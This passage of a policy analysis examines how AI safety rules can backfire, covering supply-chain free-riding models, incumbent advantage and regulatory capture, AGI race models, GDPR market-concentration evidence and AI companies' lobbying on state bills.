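A company could try to stay under the spending limit by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that there are too few frontier developers for such a scheme to go unnoticed. A spending limit would also be more likely than a revenue limit to cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars to build advanced AI without selling a product. The heavier duties in California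 and New York depend on revenue, so they could miss such a company.

Rules for whole companies make it harder for a company to escape regulation by changing its activities. The more serious drawback of these rules is that they give an advantage to companies they don't cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan take banking as a model, because American law regulates many banks according to their size and type. But after the 2008 financial crisis, much of the American mortgage business moved to nonbank lenders. Greg Buchak and colleagues (2018) found that these lenders' market share nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and attributed about 60 percent of their growth to the heavier regulation of banks.

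In AI, the work might move to smaller developers that distil or modify leading developers' models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer to this. A rule for whole companies also gives officials much more to examine than a rule for one model. They would have to understand a company's security, internal tools and research plans well enough to notice what it had left out of its reports.

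## When rules bind only one part of the supply chain

Even a rule for whole companies can miss much of the work behind an AI product, because several companies usually contribute to it. For example, a firm that sells software that summarises doctors' notes will probably start with a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer trains, tests and safeguards the model. The software firm then adapts it, checks it on clinical notes and monitors its errors. If a government regulates only the software firm, the developer may leave more of the safety work to that firm.

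*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this response can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule. The paper appeared online in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

### Two companies and one product

In the model, a developer first brings a general-purpose AI model to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Before either company invests, a regulator may set a floor, or minimum safety level, for the developer's AI model, the specialist's finished product, or both. Either company can withdraw, and then both earn nothing.

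The simplest version leaves out everything except safety. If the developer adds x units and the specialist adds y, their profits are

developer: δR(x + y) − ax²

specialist: (1 − δ)R(x + y) − by²

where R is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and a and b are cost coefficients. Because the costs are squared, each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose R is 4, the companies split revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company receives 2 for every unit of safety, whichever company adds it. The specialist's cost rises at a rate of 2y, so the specialist stops adding safety at y = 1, beyond which more safety would cost it more than it brings in. The developer stops at x = 1 for the same reason. Final safety is 2, revenue is 8, and each company earns 3, which is its 4 in revenue minus its cost of 1.

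### How a weak floor lowers safety

Now the regulator requires a safety level of 1.6 from the specialist alone. The product is already at 2, but the rule changes what the developer earns if it adds no safety itself. Without the rule, the product would then have a safety level of 1, and the developer would earn only 2. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 1.6 whatever it starts with, so the developer gets half of 6.4, or 3.2, at no cost. That is more than the 3 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety.

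The specialist now spends 2.56 and keeps 0.64, which is still better than walking away. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6, because the specialist adds 0.6 more than before and the developer adds 1 less. The industry's safety spending rises from 2 without the rule to 2.56 with it, but buys less safety because one company does all the work, including the most expensive part.

The developer prefers to add nothing if half the revenue at the floor is more than 3, which happens when the floor is above 1.5. The specialist can afford to do all the work if the floor is no higher than 2. The rule therefore backfires when the floor is between 1.5 and 2.

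| Floor for the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |

When the floor is above 2, the developer does just enough of the safety work itself to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and final safety rises with the floor. So the harmful floors are slightly below what the companies would have achieved anyway. A regulator could easily choose one of these, since companies have little reason to resist a rule they already meet. But a regulator that knows the current level of safety can avoid this by setting the floor above that level.

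This example agrees with the paper's theorem for the one-attribute case, that some floor below the unregulated level will backfire for any revenue share strictly between 0 and 1. The proof implies that a floor backfires if it is less than δR/4a below that level, as long as the specialist can afford to do all the work. Here δR/4a is 0.5, which gives the same lower limit of 1.5. The range is narrower if the developer gets a smaller share of the revenue. If its share is a quarter, only floors between 1.75 and 2 backfire, and if it is three-quarters, the range begins at about 1.26.

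### Bargaining over the revenue

The revenue share has been fixed so far, but Laufer and colleagues also let the companies choose it after the regulator announces the floor. In their worked example, which corresponds to a floor of 1.96 in the units used here, the companies choose the share that maximizes their joint profit. The developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue, each company adds 0.98 to safety, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.96. The specialist makes no profit, so it would presumably want a separate payment before agreeing.

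The companies can also avoid the backfire by bargaining. A developer with a smaller share gains less from free riding, so the companies can lower its share until it prefers to keep investing. With a floor of 1.6, a share just under 40 percent is enough. Final safety stays at 2, and joint profit falls only from 6 to about 5.9. Solving the paper's equations shows that when the companies maximise joint profit, only floors between about 1.76 and 2 backfire. If they instead maximise the poorer company's profit, the range starts at about 1.71. Bargaining cuts the largest possible loss of safety from 25 percent to between 12 and 14 percent.

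### When performance matters too

In the full model, the companies also invest in performance, and work on one goal can make the other cheaper or more expensive. Let k measure this interaction for a given company, with a positive k meaning that the two goals get in each other's way. Let p and q be the company's cost coefficients for performance and safety, and u and v the revenue that a unit of each brings in. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires if, for both companies,

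k < √(pq), k < pv/u and k < qu/v.

These conditions ensure that both companies would invest in performance and safety without any rule. They hold whenever the two goals are independent, support each other, or conflict mildly. If the market would produce no safety, a floor cannot backfire, because there is no safety to reduce. A floor also cannot backfire if it applies only to the developer.

Laufer and colleagues also solved the game on a computer for 105,651 combinations of floors, with revenue split equally. In another 49,686 games, they also varied the revenue share and compared three ways of bargaining over it. Some floors backfired under all three, and these were again set just below the unregulated level of safety. But these games all used the same costs and revenues, so they don't show how often real rules would backfire.

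The version published in 2026, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, warns against treating its results as observations about current AI policy. Yildirim's (2026) press article, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, describes the mechanism accurately, but its title suggests that any weak rule is harmful. In the model, a very weak rule has no effect, and a weak rule for developers does no harm. The EU and American rules for frontier AI place most of their duties on developers, although the EU also regulates many companies that build on the developers' models.

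### Floors for both companies

The paper's second result is more encouraging. If the regulator requires a safety level of 2 from the developer and 4 from the specialist, each company adds 2 units of safety and earns 8 − 4 = 4. The product is twice as safe as it was without the rule, and both companies are better off.

| Floors | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
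| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 for the developer only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 for the specialist only | 4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2 for the developer, 4 for the specialist | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The companies can't reach this outcome by promising each other to invest more. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. If the developer kept its promise and added 2, the specialist could earn 5 by adding only 1, and the developer would be left with 2. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't add 2. A rule that binds both companies removes the temptation to add less, much as a common rule does for racing developers in Gan's model.

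Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue share strictly between 0 and 1, both companies gain if the regulator sets floors slightly above what they would do on their own. When performance also matters, this result holds only if safety and performance neither conflict nor support each other too strongly. If the two goals support each other strongly enough, the companies already invest heavily in both, and stricter floors could make the product safer without making the companies richer.

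Laufer and colleagues suggest this could be why companies sometimes ask for regulation. Large companies may also have less cooperative reasons, such as wanting a rule that costs their smaller rivals more than it costs them.

Including the developer helps only if its floor is high enough. If the specialist has to reach 1.6 and the developer only 0.3, the developer does the minimum and earns 3.11, so final safety still falls to 1.6. With a floor of 0.5, doing the minimum would earn the developer only 2.95, so it would go back to adding 1. In this case, a regulator can keep the rules from backfiring by requiring half of what the developer would do voluntarily.

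### Competition and other customers

The model has only one developer, so a specialist that receives an unsafe AI model cannot switch to another developer. In the example with a floor of 1.6, the specialist earns 0.64 after the developer stops investing. It would earn 3 by switching to a rival developer that still added 1 unit of safety on the same terms. Competition between developers could therefore prevent the backfire if specialists can compare AI models and switch easily. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future research.

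Developers also sell the same AI model to many specialists, whose products may fall under different rules. In the paper's example, three specialists face the same floor, and all three products become less safe. But its equations allow for a rule that covers only some specialists. Suppose a developer supplies a medical software company and a tutoring app company. Customers in each market pay 2 per unit of safety, and the other assumptions are as before. Without regulation, the developer adds 1 unit to the shared model, each specialist adds 0.5, and both products have a safety level of 1.5.

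A floor of 1.6 for medical software is above the current level, so it isn't weak in the paper's sense. But the developer no longer needs to invest for the medical market, so it cuts its contribution to 0.5, the amount the tutoring market justifies. The safety of medical software rises from 1.5 to 1.6, while that of the tutoring app falls from 1.5 to 1. Whether total risk rises depends on how dangerous each product is. A regulator that looked only at medical software would consider the rule a success. The effect is smaller if the regulated market is a small part of the developer's business. If that market brought in a tenth of the revenue, the developer would cut its safety work by at most a tenth.

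### Hidden flaws and uncertain penalties

In the model, the specialist knows how safe the developer's AI is and can add exactly the safety it lacks. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer acknowledges that a real specialist can't easily find flaws it has inherited. Hidden flaws would make the outcome worse, but not necessarily because of the rule. If the specialist and its customers wrongly believed that the developer had added 1 unit of safety, the developer could add nothing and earn 4 with or without a floor, so it would have little reason to invest in either case.

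Some safety work can't move downstream. A small software company can't protect the developer's servers from thieves or change how the developer trained the AI. If a specialist can't do the work that its floor requires, the developer has to do it or lose the sale. The theoretical model also leaves out the possibility that the specialist makes the AI less safe. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples removed much of its resistance to harmful requests, and that even harmless training data could weaken its safeguards. A floor for the specialist could help prevent this kind of damage.

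This result does not depend much on the assumption that penalties are certain. If a specialist could ignore the floor of 1.6 and face an expected fine of only 0.1, the developer would have to add about 0.28 units to make compliance worthwhile. The developer would still earn 3.12, and final safety would still fall to 1.6. The backfire disappears only if the expected fine is below about 0.02, which is less than 1 percent of the specialist's profit without regulation. The specialist needs little incentive to comply because the floor is so close to what it would do anyway.

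### Whether buyers pay for safety

The result depends much more on how much customers will pay for safety. If they paid 1 per unit of safety instead of 4, the unregulated product would have a safety level of only 0.5, and the same floor of 1.6 would more than triple it. The harmful floors would then lie between 0.375 and 0.5.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that American carmakers once believed safety didn't sell. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in a 1956 safety campaign, but this gave it no advantage over its competitors. Business customers probably care more about AI errors that would cost them money, such as a wrong dose in a patient's notes. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. The model's warning therefore applies better to ordinary product failures than to the extreme risks behind most frontier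 AI laws, because the market provides less protection against those risks to begin with.

### Food, airbags and medical implants

To explain the model, Laufer imagines a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who then become careless. A similar change in Britain had a different result. Food retailers could previously defend themselves in court by showing that a supplier had guaranteed its product, but the Food Safety Act 1990 required them to show that they had taken all reasonable precautions themselves. Supermarkets responded by inspecting their suppliers more closely and making them meet detailed standards, which the British Retail Consortium combined into a common standard in 1998. Economists Jill Hobbs and William Kerr (1992) linked the Act to closer monitoring of suppliers.

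British law also imposed duties on suppliers, so this is not a clean test of a rule that binds only the downstream firm. It does show that regulated buyers with enough power can push safety work back up the supply chain. A supermarket has that power over a small sandwich supplier because it can drop the supplier. The food industry may be a better guide to how a large bank or hospital chain would deal with an AI developer than to how a small software company would, since the small company can't send inspectors to OpenAI.

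Even a powerful company can badly misjudge a part it is legally responsible for when the supplier hides information about it. American law requires carmakers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but carmakers rely on suppliers for many parts. In 2017, the Japanese company Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data about its airbag inflators. Some of the inflators exploded and killed drivers and passengers. The case is not an example of the backfire in the model, since there is no sign that Takata committed the fraud because the law placed duties on carmakers.

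Holding suppliers responsible has its own risks. In the early 1990s, American patients with faulty implants sued the companies that had supplied the plastics and silicones in them. Implants were a tiny part of these companies' business, and several stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that innovation in implants fell substantially as a result, while patenting in the materials themselves did not change noticeably. In 1998, Congress protected the suppliers from most such lawsuits.

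A general-purpose AI developer is in a similar position when it sells to a small but risky market. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer loses all its business if it walks away. In practice, it could ban medical uses and keep its other customers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend looking for regulatory targets across the whole AI ecosystem, which would include checking whether a developer can simply leave a market. If the developer leaves, the specialist may give up on the product or build it on a free model from a less careful developer.

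## Safety standards that favour established firms

A standard that binds every company in a market can still change which companies survive. Incumbents, the firms already established when the standard is introduced, often find it easier to meet than newcomers do, because they have more sales to pay for compliance and may have helped write the requirements.

Even if a safety standard favours established firms and reduces competition, it may not make AI more dangerous, because competition is one of the reasons developers hurry. People who oppose AI safety rules often cite the advantage to established firms and conclude that the rules will make AI more dangerous.

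### Where the advantage comes from

Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they hardly depend on how much a company sells. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a product with a thousand customers as for one with a million. Suppose a standard costs every company $20 million a year, and each company's profit was 10 percent of revenue before the standard took effect.

| Annual revenue | Profit before the standard | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit after |
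|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.2% | $980 million |
| $600 million | $60 million | 3.3% | $40 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | 20% | −$10 million |

The smallest company will probably close, even if its product is as safe as the others'. If the standard exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the smallest company survives, and the heaviest burden falls on the company with $600 million, a more serious challenger to the leader. The exemption also discourages growth. A company with $490 million in revenue would need to reach about $690 million before its profit recovered from the cost of crossing the threshold.

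The leader loses $20 million too, so it doesn't automatically gain from the standard. Even if it took over all of the smallest company's customers at its usual profit margin, it would earn only $10 million more. But *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then produce less, and the market price goes up. In the example, a price rise of just over 0.2 percent would cover the leader's loss if it kept all its customers. The paper noted that this is a safer way to weaken rivals than selling below cost, because the company doesn't have to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

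Regulators can also favour established firms by basing a rule on what those firms already do. In 2007, the toymaker Mattel recalled millions of toys, some because of lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring independent testing of children's products, but it let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the regulator judged the laboratory free from company pressure. Mattel won that approval in 2009. Someone who made wooden toys in a workshop had no laboratory and had to pay an outside one, until Congress relaxed the requirements for small manufacturers in 2011.

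### Capture and coalitions

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. No consumer has much reason to fight it, but each company has a reason to hire lobbyists. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning that officials come to serve the industry they oversee.

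Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Officially, the limits protected roads, but railways also wanted them low because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Limits were higher in states with many farm trucks, whose owners could vote, and lower in states where railways carried freight only short distances and so faced more competition from trucks. States with better roads also set higher limits, so the official reason was not just a pretext.

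Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules often have sincere supporters. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors were shut for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and didn't have to cooperate with the bootleggers or even know they were helping them.

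In an essay, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that AI regulation is especially easy to capture because lawmakers depend on the companies to explain the technology. The motive is plausible, but the essay does not identify an AI law that large developers obtained in this way. The institute reports that the lead in frontier AI has shifted among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. This competition gives the leaders a reason to want protection, but also suggests that they have not yet obtained much.

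Yandle's theory is little help in judging whether a particular rule is worth having. A Sunday closing law might reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit from it. However, a coalition can change the form of a rule, as it did with the American rules for power plants.

### Exemptions for old power plants

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the federal government limited emissions from new power plants and left existing ones mostly to the states, whose rules were often looser. From 1977, companies also needed a permit and modern pollution controls if they made major modifications to an old plant. Many in Congress expected the old plants to close within a few decades. But the rules gave plant owners a reason to keep them running and to avoid improvements that regulators might treat as major modifications.

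The 1977 changes also led to a requirement that new coal plants remove a large share of the sulphur from their emissions. In practice, even plants that burned low-sulphur coal from the western states had to install expensive equipment called scrubbers. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), traced this requirement to an alliance between environmental groups and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would have lost customers if plants could comply by switching to western coal.

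Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that the stricter treatment of new plants made the average plant about three years older, but found no statistically significant increase in emissions as a result. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone (2004) found that the permit rules made modifications to existing factories in New York State less likely, but found little evidence that the rules delayed closures.

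Old plants were certainly dirtier. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that generating units that had started operating by 1978 produced 45 percent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide from fossil-fuel units. That comparison does not show how many of the older units would have closed if they had faced the same rules as new ones. The evidence suggests that the exemption offset only part of the Clean Air Act's benefit. In 1990, Congress extended federal sulphur limits to existing plants.

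The EU AI Act contains a similar exemption. Most high-risk AI systems already on the market when the Act's requirements for them take effect have to comply only if someone later significantly changes their design. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might therefore avoid redesigning it, even if the new design would be safer. The effect is probably smaller than it was for power plants, because a coal plant can run for fifty years and most AI products become outdated much sooner. It matters most for software that customers rarely replace.

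*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) draws on the economist W. Kip Viscusi to describe a broader version of the problem. Regulators and courts tend to judge a new risk more strictly than a familiar one, so they may delay a product that is safer than those already in use. Developers may also stick to established training methods to avoid legal trouble, even when a new method would make their models safer.

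### When fewer competitors means less risk

If a standard does keep companies out of the market, total risk may fall. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

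A simple lottery shows one reason more rivals can make speed more attractive. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. If one of four equal firms becomes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 25 to 26.8 percent, a relative gain of about 7 percent.

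Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of building AGI changes from positive to negative for the firm that succeeds, but the firms race anyway. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose that the winner gains 100 if all goes well, and that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value if the firm wins | Expected value if a rival wins | Value if nobody builds AGI |
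|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| 40% | −20 | −80 | 0 |

When the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if someone will build it anyway, a firm would rather win and expect to lose 20 than let a rival win and expect to lose 80. The expected value of winning turns negative when the probability of catastrophe passes one third, so the critical number of firms in this example is the number at which competition pushes the probability past one third. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests this may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

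In such a model, a standard could lower total risk by deterring new firms, even if it made no individual product safer. Gan also finds that developers race harder when there are more of them, although in his main model each newcomer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed supply.

A standard that keeps newcomers out may also leave more money and chips for the leaders. In the model, more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. They also lower the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives if there are few firms, because those firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but raise it if there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and less dangerous in one with many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In a related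 result, Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer lets it win the race while maintaining a very high level of safety. But if extra resources make AGI arrive sooner, governments and researchers also have less time to prepare for it.

The model does not imply that every new competitor is harmful. A publicly funded project that put safety before speed could lower overall risk and encourage private firms to be more careful too.

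### When two competitors are the worst number

Polborn, one of the same economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about market size a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest, but if any competitor goes past an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so nobody gains safety by being stricter than the others, and in equilibrium all competitors choose the same level.

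The temptation to loosen restrictions a little further depends on

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)),

where N is the number of competitors, α measures how strongly a better technology improves the odds of winning, and π is the value of winning to the most reckless competitor, when a catastrophe costs 1. With α equal to 1 and π equal to 0.5, this is 0.100 for two competitors, 0.095 for three and 0.083 for four, so additional competitors make everyone more careful. In a bigger field, a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is about as bad as before.

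The result changes if the prize is large. When π is 3, the temptation is 0.30 with two competitors, 0.33 with three and 0.32 with four. Having two competitors is worst only if the most reckless competitor values winning no more than it fears the catastrophe. Polborn also finds that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, however many competitors there are.

The two models differ because, in the earlier one, caution uses no resources, and a newcomer adds danger of its own only if it is more reckless than every other firm. In the later one, each newcomer leaves the other firms a smaller share of a fixed supply of resources. Frontier AI resembles the later model because chips and skilled researchers are scarce, but it also resembles the earlier one because a single poorly restricted system might cause a catastrophe.

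Polborn's model also suggests that a standard would make everyone safer if it excluded the most reckless competitor, but could increase risk if it excluded a careful one. High compliance costs mainly exclude companies that are short of money, which are not necessarily the reckless ones.

### What competition can do for safety

Studies of English hospitals suggest that the effect of competition on safety depends on what customers can compare. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that paid for treatment. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that competition in this period increased deaths after heart attacks. After reforms in 2006, the government fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

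Customers can easily compare the prices and abilities of AI models. They can also notice ordinary faults, such as invented facts, so competition may well reduce those faults. But they cannot easily tell which model is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on other people. For catastrophic risk, competition between AI developers is probably more like hospital competition in the 1990s.

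Frazier is more optimistic, expecting large customers to prefer the safer of two equally capable models. He suggests that business leaders may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT because of Grok's risks. He also argues that companies without serious competitors stagnate. His main example is the American telegraph company Western Union, which charged 38 cents for ten words in the 1880s, when twenty words cost 25 cents in England. The comparison does not support his argument, because the Post Office had run Britain's inland telegraph as a monopoly since the government nationalised it in 1870. Frazier acknowledges that having many frontier developers could make loss of control or model theft more likely.

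A better argument for competition is that it helps outsiders judge whether a company is being careful. If a developer claims that a safeguard is impossible, a regulator can point to another developer that uses it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A regulator with only one developer to oversee would have no such comparison, and might hesitate to punish a company that the country depended on. Employees who objected to that company's practices would also have fewer other places to work.

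Excluded developers may also continue to add risk by modifying freely available models that fall below the standards' threshold. If they joined a leading company instead, they would help it move faster.

### The GDPR and market concentration

The best evidence on whether digital regulation favours large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU, and violations can lead to fines of up to 4 percent of their global revenue.

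*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 from what appeared to be a computer in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the number of links between websites and vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Three quarters of that drop came within two days of the enforcement date. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent.

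By the end of the year, the overall fall in vendor use and rise in concentration had both disappeared. In advertising, however, vendor use was still 6 percent below its earlier level and concentration was 6.3 percent above it. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group, so they could not separate the recovery from that trend. Enforcement was also weak, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The study is therefore much better evidence of a short-run advantage for large vendors than of a lasting one.

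Apps provide more direct evidence about newcomers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

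Janßen and colleagues explain the fall in new apps by comparing an app's expected revenue with its development cost. Suppose an app would cost $10,000 to develop and bring in $12,500. If the law raises the cost to $12,000 and cuts the revenue to $11,500, the developer will not launch it. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so the law also discouraged apps that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. The researchers estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 percent.

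The size of the effect is uncertain because the law applied so widely that there was no clear group of unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the app market in 2018 could therefore explain part of the fall.

Neither study shows that the GDPR made privacy worse. The apps became less intrusive after the law took effect, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Websites shared data with fewer companies for a while, although more of the remaining sharing went to Google and Facebook. The studies support the claim that a standard can reduce competition, at least temporarily, but they offer little evidence that it increases the harm it is meant to prevent.

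### Compliance costs for AI companies

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require companies to have a quality management system. A 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and others estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up from scratch, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These costs are largely fixed, so they are a much heavier burden for a company with one product than for a company with fifty.

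Later that year, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used the study to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He also calculated that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system, enough to cut its profits by 40 percent. Researchers at CEPS replied that he had misread their work. The highest costs applied only to companies that had none of the required practices, and many companies already have a quality management system for other reasons. The researchers also expected only a small share of AI systems to count as high-risk.

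Both estimates were forecasts based on a draft of the law. The final version gives small companies some relief, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. The estimates also predate the rules for general-purpose models, so they are little help in assessing the law's effect on frontier developers.

For those developers, compliance is probably a minor barrier to entry. If a company spends $5 billion a year on chips and staff, a compliance bill of $20 million adds 0.4 percent to its costs. The paperwork would deter few investors who could afford the chips. A strict licensing system could be a much greater obstacle if it let officials refuse permission or take years to decide.

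### What AI companies have lobbied for

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Critics saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors, although Altman also said that the rules should not burden smaller companies. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act. The French start-up Mistral, then less than a year old, also campaigned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, with support from the French government.

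*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits for signs of industry influence. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. The most common were arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or disputed interpretations of existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Both mainly involve companies resisting regulation, whereas the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that large companies will seek it. The study counts reported cases around a few prominent events, so it does not measure how often companies got the outcome they wanted.

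American state bills are a better test of the theory because companies had to take positions on specific texts. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It required safety plans, annual audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after lawmakers made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill. Many start-ups opposed it even though it would not have covered their own models, partly because they feared that large companies would stop releasing models for others to build on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

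Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. Technology trade associations opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements by complying with federal or European ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised the original version of New York's RAISE Act, partly because he thought its fines could threaten smaller companies, although it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, later campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version Hochul signed, which was closer to California's law.

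Several large developers fought the stricter bills, and the laws that passed place most of their duties on large developers. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that large developers wrote these laws to keep out small competitors. Start-ups below the threshold in Illinois's SB 315 don't need its audits, which would be a heavy fixed cost for them.

Large developers could still use these laws against each other. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one would mean less work for it than for a rival without one. But by the time California passed SB 53, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published their own. And as UChicago Harris points out, a company may support a common rule simply to relieve the pressure to race.

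## Disclosure that passes technical knowledge to rivals

Most American rules for frontier AI require developers to explain what they do, and competitors can read the explanations. If a company has to describe how it found a dangerous ability in its model, a rival may learn how to look for that ability in its own models, and perhaps how to strengthen it. A disclosure rule backfires if the capability research it speeds up adds more risk than outside scrutiny removes.

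In Gan's ideal case, every developer publishes every finding at once, so nobody can get ahead. Real disclosure rules cover only a small part of what developers know, so they could help a rival catch up without ending the race.

### What a rival could learn

A rival gains most from information that saves it expensive work and that it couldn't easily get elsewhere. The table ranks five kinds of disclosure from least to most helpful. The ranking is a judgment and depends on how much detail a company gives.

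| What a developer discloses | How it could speed up a rival |
|---|---|
| That a result is possible | The rival moves money and staff to a problem it might have avoided |
| Which approach worked | It skips approaches that would have failed |
| How to test for an ability | It can measure its progress, and sometimes train on similar tests |
| A model's visible reasoning | It can train its own model on the worked solutions |
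| Training details | It can repeat the process with far fewer experiments |

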